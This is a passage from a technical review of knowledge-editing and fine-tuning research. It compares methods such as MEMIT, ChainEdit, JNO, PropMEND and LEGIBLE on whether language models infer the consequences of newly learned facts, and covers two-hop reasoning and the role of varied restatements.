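Adding facts can also make the original edit less reliable. With MEMIT on Llama, the share of successful edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. In MEMIT, facts about Alice's father and Alice's mother have nearly the same key because they share a subject, but they need different outputs. A version of MEMIT that merges edits with the same subject raised the success rate to 98.2%.

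With MEMIT, the derived facts raised logical generalisation by 40 points, but scores on compositional questions rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, and alias accuracy fell from 75.7% to 65.8%. With LoRA, compositional scores rose from 41.7% to 51.0%. The largest improvement was on the questions the rules were written to cover.

Scores without the derived facts were low even when the model had the necessary background knowledge. Dong and colleagues made a version of the test that kept only questions whose linking facts the model knew. On this version, logical generalisation with the merged version of MEMIT was 19.5% for the edited fact alone and 71.0% when ChainEdit added the derived facts.

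Putting the linking facts in the prompt, without ChainEdit, raised the score on compositional questions from 33.2% to 68.4%. The score on logical generalisation rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%. The model could often follow a chain when the prompt supplied the missing fact, but it had more trouble applying logical rules, such as the rule that if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling.

### Planning related edits together

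*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ChainEdit's rules but changes how the edit is computed. Its method, JNO, starts by building a neighbourhood for each edit, which includes related changes and facts to preserve. If the edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the related changes include the first lady, from Jill Biden to Melania Trump, and the facts to preserve include the capital and the currency.

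MEMIT chooses an output vector for each fact separately and then looks for a weight change that fits them all. JNO chooses the outputs together by minimising

Σᵢ −ln P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ_{i<j} sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

Here kᵢ is the key of a fact that should change, vᵢ is its planned output and oᵢ is its new answer. The first sum makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each change small, especially when dᵢ is high, meaning kᵢ points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to preserve. The third makes outputs similar when their keys are close, because sᵢⱼ grows as the distance between the keys shrinks.

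The third sum is needed because one matrix has to produce all the outputs. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their planned outputs are 5 apart, the matrix must stretch some directions at least fiftyfold, which is likely to disturb other facts. Before changing any weights, JNO also checks whether the planned outputs still produce the intended answers. On Llama 3 8B, it rejected 31 of 839 edits at this point, but those edits still counted in the final scores.

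JNO reached 72.1% on logical generalisation, compared with 63.1% for the best of nine other methods. Huang and colleagues then tested whether this gain came from the extra facts or from the joint calculation. All four versions in the table change the weights the way MEMIT does.

| What the method uses | Logical generalisation | Compositional questions | Aliases | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
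| Edited fact alone | 58.5% | 39.1% | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| With implied facts | 61.2% | 43.6% | 65.8% | 43.2% |
| With implied and preserved facts | 61.6% | 43.9% | 66.2% | 46.5% |
| The same facts, planned jointly | 69.7% | 55.8% | 71.1% | 69.2% |

Adding implied facts improved logical generalisation by only about three points here, compared with 40 in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Joint planning added eight points and improved specificity far more than the extra facts did, which suggests that how the edit is calculated matters more than the data.

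The two experiments are hard to reconcile, however, because their baselines differ so much. With the edited fact alone, Huang and colleagues report 58.5%, three times Dong and colleagues' figure for MEMIT on the same part of RippleEdits with a Llama model of the same size. Huang and colleagues made the edits one batch after another, which would normally lower the score, while Dong and colleagues undid each edit before the next. Differences in scoring or editing setup could explain the gap. With a baseline that high, implied facts can raise the score by much less.

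Huang and colleagues write that every method in the main comparison received the same related facts. But on all four measures, MEMIT's scores there are within 0.3 points of its scores in the first row above, where it had only the edited fact. If MEMIT did not use the related facts in the main comparison, JNO's lead over it partly reflects extra data. The four-row experiment is therefore the better test of joint planning.

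Huang and colleagues gained little accuracy by extending the neighbourhood to consequences two steps away. The score on compositional questions rose from 55.8% to 56.3%, while the time per edit rose from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds. Either the extra facts did not match the tested ones, or one local change could not make good use of them. The researchers also point out that two weight changes can produce the same answers for every fact in a neighbourhood but different answers about a consequence outside it. The same is true of fine-tuning on a finite set of documents.

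ChainEdit and JNO both keep the weight change local while broadening the data, and neither shows that a local edit can carry over to consequences nobody listed. PropMEND can do this to some extent, but mostly for the kinds of consequence its hypernetwork was trained on. The results suggest that propagation mainly requires broader data. How the weight change is calculated then affects how many of the facts the model can absorb without damaging others.

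### Training once or generating text each time

A hypernetwork takes a lot of work to prepare, but it is quick to use once trained. For 50 facts, PropMEND added 102 seconds to the time the model needed to answer the test questions, or about two seconds per fact. MEMIT added 1,059 seconds and continued pretraining added 1,442. PropMEND also needed about 10 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 5 for MEMIT and 25 for continued pretraining. These figures exclude training the hypernetwork and preparing the thousands of facts and questions used to train it.

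Generating text costs money for every new fact. Slocum and colleagues' documents cost $16 to $80 per false claim, plus training. A plausible new fact costs less because it needs fewer documents, and a short list of implications costs much less. ChainEdit needs only a few queries to the model per edit, though Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the set of rules expands. JNO took about seven seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, not counting the time to build the neighbourhoods in advance.

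A hypernetwork is most useful to a developer who regularly updates the same kinds of facts, such as who holds an office or where a company has its headquarters. Its accuracy drops sharply on varied material. It also works on the gradients of one language model, so a new model would generally need a new hypernetwork, while generated documents can train any model.

PropMEND is also unproven for large updates. Liu and colleagues tested it on only one update at a time, with short answers. In preliminary trials, the edited models wrote worse long answers.

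## Whether models infer consequences or repeat what the text covered

Suppose a generated document about Stephen Hawking's invented Russian birth mentions that the capital of his home country is Moscow. A model trained on it may later answer "Moscow" just by recalling that sentence. Such coverage of tested consequences can raise scores by itself, as in Yang and colleagues' mathematical model of EntiGraph, where the trained model infers nothing. Coverage is also hard to rule out when researchers prompt the generator for "all the logical consequences", as in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, and in the Fermi estimates that Slocum and colleagues used.

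### Keeping the answer out of the text

To test inference, researchers have to leave the consequence out of the training text and check that the model knows every fact the inference requires. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on six small models, using biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly did not know. One training question asks which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another asks which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The held-out question combines the two by asking which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. After fine-tuning, the models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the combined questions.

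Holding out a question from training does not ensure that a model must infer the answer. In another question type from the same study, a model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that it carries propiolactone. The test asks which protein carries both. Accuracy was between 77% and 98%, but the answer is the same word the model learned to give for each drug separately, so the model can answer correctly without comparing the two facts.

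### When the new fact is the middle step

Two-step questions about edited facts have the same problem. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi sorted the 300 MQuAKE questions used to test Qwen 2.5 7B and found that 241 end in the edited object, while in the other 59 an old fact follows the new one. Fine-tuning scores 71% overall, but it averages 81% on the 241 questions and 30% on the other 59.

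One edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia". The table gives accuracy on 213 questions of this kind.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on the edit and paraphrases | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| With practice questions by another model (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% |
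| With the model's own multi-step questions | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The first row shows that models often fail to chain facts, even ones they learned in pretraining. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports the same failure in three smaller models, which recalled nearly every fact in 20 familiar chains but completed only 11 or 12 of the chains. They typically failed by stopping at the middle step, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

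The practice questions in the third row raised Qwen 2.5's overall MQuAKE score from 71% to 75%, but did not help when the new fact was the middle step. Shi reports that they helped only on questions whose answers already appeared in the training text. This is direct evidence that training a model on some consequences of a fact does not always teach it to infer others. But these methods used far less text than synthetic document fine-tuning (the fourth row used only about five questions per edit), so a larger and more varied training set might do better.

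Shi also checked whether the answers to the 213 questions appear anywhere in the edits or their paraphrases, and found that 31 do. Without those questions, fine-tuning's score falls to between 20% and 22%, so it got roughly 80% of the 31 right. Some of those successes may come from lenient scoring, which accepts the answer anywhere in the output. If the answer is "Paris", "University of Paris" counts as correct.

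### Stored as an answer

Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning stores a new fact as something to output, not in a form the model can use for the next step. To answer the question about Lipnitskaya's language, the model has to represent her country as Latvia early enough for its remaining layers to look up the language. Researchers call the middle entity, here Latvia, the bridge.

To find out where this happens, Shi replaced the model's internal state at the end of phrases like "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" with the state it has when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Latvia". On chains outside the test set, replacing the state in the early-to-middle layers restored most of the accuracy the model has when the question names the country, but replacing it in late layers did not.

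Shi then compared the states in edited versions of Qwen 2.5 7B with the states for the old and new entities. At the layer where the model finishes using the bridge, the state was closer to the new entity's in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after fine-tuning. So a model that can state that Lipnitskaya is Latvian often still represents her country as Russia in its middle layers when it looks up the language.

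The replacement experiment also worked on fine-tuned models, which is stronger evidence than the distances. When Shi inserted the state for the new entity and changed nothing else, Qwen 2.5's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. This suggests the model can still take the second step when given the right bridge entity.

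LEGIBLE, the proposed remedy, trains the model to form that state itself. Its loss is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep), with L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖².

L_LM is the ordinary next-word loss on the edit and its paraphrases. The vector h(d) is the edited model's state at the end of a description d, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the original model's state for the input "Latvia". L_read is zero when h(d) equals e. L_keep penalizes changes to the states for three other people's citizenship, and w is the weight on both L_read and L_keep.

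The training text contains no multi-step questions, but LEGIBLE more than doubled fine-tuning's score on them and beat the models' accuracy on their original facts. The gain remains when the 31 questions whose answers occur in the training text are excluded, and on questions worded differently from the trained descriptions. Under stricter scoring, which rejects answers that name the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 45–53%, compared with 30–37% for the original facts and 11–21% for fine-tuning. LEGIBLE's specificity was better than fine-tuning's but still poor. The edited models kept only 46–66% of their correct answers about the same relation for other subjects.

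AlphaEdit also did much better than fine-tuning, although it uses no generated consequences either. It kept at least 93% of those neighbouring answers. But it scored only 2–12% when the edited fact was the second step in a chain, because the question then doesn't name the edit's subject. Together, the AlphaEdit and LEGIBLE results weaken the case that propagation mainly needs broader data. For chains that start from the new fact, how a model stores the fact can matter more than extra text about its consequences.

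### Two facts learned separately

In Shi's 213 questions, the second fact comes from pretraining. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested chains in which both facts are new. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They held out the question of where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included two-step questions and answers for 450 other sets of facts, to give the models practice in chaining.

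The models learned the single facts, but they scored at chance on the held-out questions when they had to answer immediately. They did well when they could write out the steps. A model that first writes "Hay" has the name in its context and can then recall the birthplace. These answers are also inferences, since the training text never links Russ to Showing, but the model makes the inference while answering.

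The models answered more accurately without written steps when the two facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues point out that training can then associate Russ directly with Showing, so the higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the models chained the facts. They also tried to make the models store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, but this did not help.

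Models did better when only the first fact was new. For example, a model might learn that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then be asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama answered about 20% of these questions correctly. Shi reran this test and got 17% after fine-tuning, but the model had scored 8% before any training, so learning the new fact added only about nine points. LEGIBLE reached 49%. The limit was about 67%, Llama's accuracy when the question named the real entity directly.

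Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a possible reason why it helps if the second fact comes from pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on invented single facts and on two-step combinations of some of those facts. The models learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had served as a second step elsewhere in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, their accuracy stayed near chance, even though they could recall it. The first fact did not need this practice. Facts from pretraining have probably served as second steps many times, while a fact introduced in fine-tuning may never have.

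Training data can help a model infer consequences without stating them. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds examples that map each bridge entity to itself, and in its synthetic experiments this made two-step answers reliable. The experiments don't establish whether the same addition would work in a large pretrained model.

### Learning to draw one kind of consequence

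Training on consequences can also teach a model to infer new ones. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, began by testing how the layers that store a fact affect the model's ability to infer its consequences. They fine-tuned the 32-layer model OLMo-7B on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" while keeping some layers frozen, then ranked the possible answers by probability. A rank of 0 means the correct answer was the most probable.

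| Frozen layers | New fact first: recall | New fact first: consequence | New fact second: recall | New fact second: consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| All (no training) | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The model perfectly recalled new facts, such as that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo, whichever layers training could change. But freezing the first 24 layers made it much worse at inferring that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Freezing the last eight made it worse at inferences where the new fact is the second step, such as naming the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. This matches AlphaEdit's uneven results, because AlphaEdit changes early layers.

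Feng and colleagues got good results without freezing any layers, which seems to conflict with Shi's 30%. Their test is easier, since the model only has to rank a fixed set of answers. They also found that inference appeared only at certain learning rates, and chose the rates at which it appeared most reliably.

They then tested how a model learns to draw such consequences. They paired cities with animals, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger", and trained models on both kinds of sentence, but no sentence linked Tokyo to the tiger directly. The models then learned "dax" facts about new people. They could infer the matching "wug" facts if, in the earlier training, the "dax" facts had come before the "wug" facts or been mixed with them. Models that had seen all the "wug" facts first did much worse, even though they had learned the same sentences.

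The explanation is that a model that already knows a fact can learn its consequence by using that fact, which trains the connection between them. A model that does not know the fact yet can only memorise the consequence. To test this, the researchers isolated the weight change from the second stage of training and added it to a model with different facts:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F).

W_F is a model trained on the original facts, W_F,Impl is the same model after further training on their consequences, and W_F′ is a model trained on facts that assign people to other cities. Adding the difference W_F,Impl − W_F to W_F′ improved the mean rank of the consequences of the new assignments from 9.13 to 1.13, although no model had trained on those consequences. As a control, the researchers instead added the change from training on the consequences alone, which gave a mean rank of 8.38.

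The added weights also carried over some of the original consequences, so the model had learned both a general connection and particular answers. This is good evidence that text about consequences can teach a model to infer them as well as repeat them. But the new people lived in the same cities as the old ones, so the experiment shows inference only within one familiar pattern. The result suggests that developers who generate training text should teach the facts before their consequences or mix the two.

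### How retellings make a fact accessible

Varied restatements of a fact can help even when they don't include its consequences. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives six facts, including birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

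| Biographies per person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| Same wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings in varied orders | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly but could not answer questions about it. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the models' internal state at different points in a biography. For the employer, accuracy was about 2% until just before the text named the company, where it reached nearly 100%. The models had apparently tied the employer to the combination of birth date, university and other details before it, which a question giving only the name does not supply. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly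 from the start of a biography, so the models had linked each fact to the person's name.

Including several biographies of some people in the training text also helped the model answer questions about other people. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so varied text seems to help only with facts presented in a similar form.

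No training question covered the people in the test, so the model isn't just repeating answers it was trained on. But each answer is a fact stated in the person's biography, so the test measures access to stated facts rather than inference of new ones. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyzes this kind of access mathematically in a much simpler model. In that model, retellings improve access, but facts can remain inaccessible if the fine-tuning questions cover too few of the ways pretraining expressed them.

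### What predicts generalisation

The classifiers in the biography experiments measured whether a fact was linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state is enough to identify it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tested whether the linear readability of existing knowledge predicts how well a model can build on that knowledge. The tests covered 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

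For each relation, they replaced the answers with random labels. For example, every European place might get the label "crab" and every Asian place "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on text that presented the labels for some of the places as emblems in a novel, without mentioning continents, and then tested it on the remaining places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich, even though the training text never gives Munich's label.

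The researchers compared two possible predictors of generalisation to held-out subjects, both measured before fine-tuning. One was recall, the model's accuracy when asked for the continent. The other was the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted the continent from the model's internal state at the place's name. Across relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with generalisation at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, while recall correlated at 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier's accuracy remained a strong predictor (0.70 to 0.82) after the researchers controlled for recall, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus.

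A strong correlation is partly to be expected, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model both learn from some places and then have to sort others. The comparison with recall is more informative, because it shows that a model can reliably answer questions about a relation and still be unable to use it when learning something new. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also tended to follow the classifier's. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

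These experiments measure generalisation from many examples, not deduction from a single fact. Paris alone gives the model no reason to label Munich "crab"; it must first see that European places share a label. The result may still help explain why held-out categories were so hard in the Google DeepMind study, where invented words gave the model little existing structure to build on.

### Which consequences models infer

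The clearest case of inference is a question that requires a model to start from a new fact and then use one from pretraining. Models answer some of these questions even when the training text does not contain the answer, but after plain fine-tuning they do so much less reliably than with their original facts. Models can also extend a pattern to new people or places after training on many examples of it.

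There is little evidence that models can combine two separately learned new facts without writing out the steps. There is also little evidence that they can infer the reverse of a new fact, because the near-perfect scores after augmentation came from text that probably stated the tested reversals. Alias questions cannot show whether a model inferred the answer or repeated it, because the answer is usually the new object itself.
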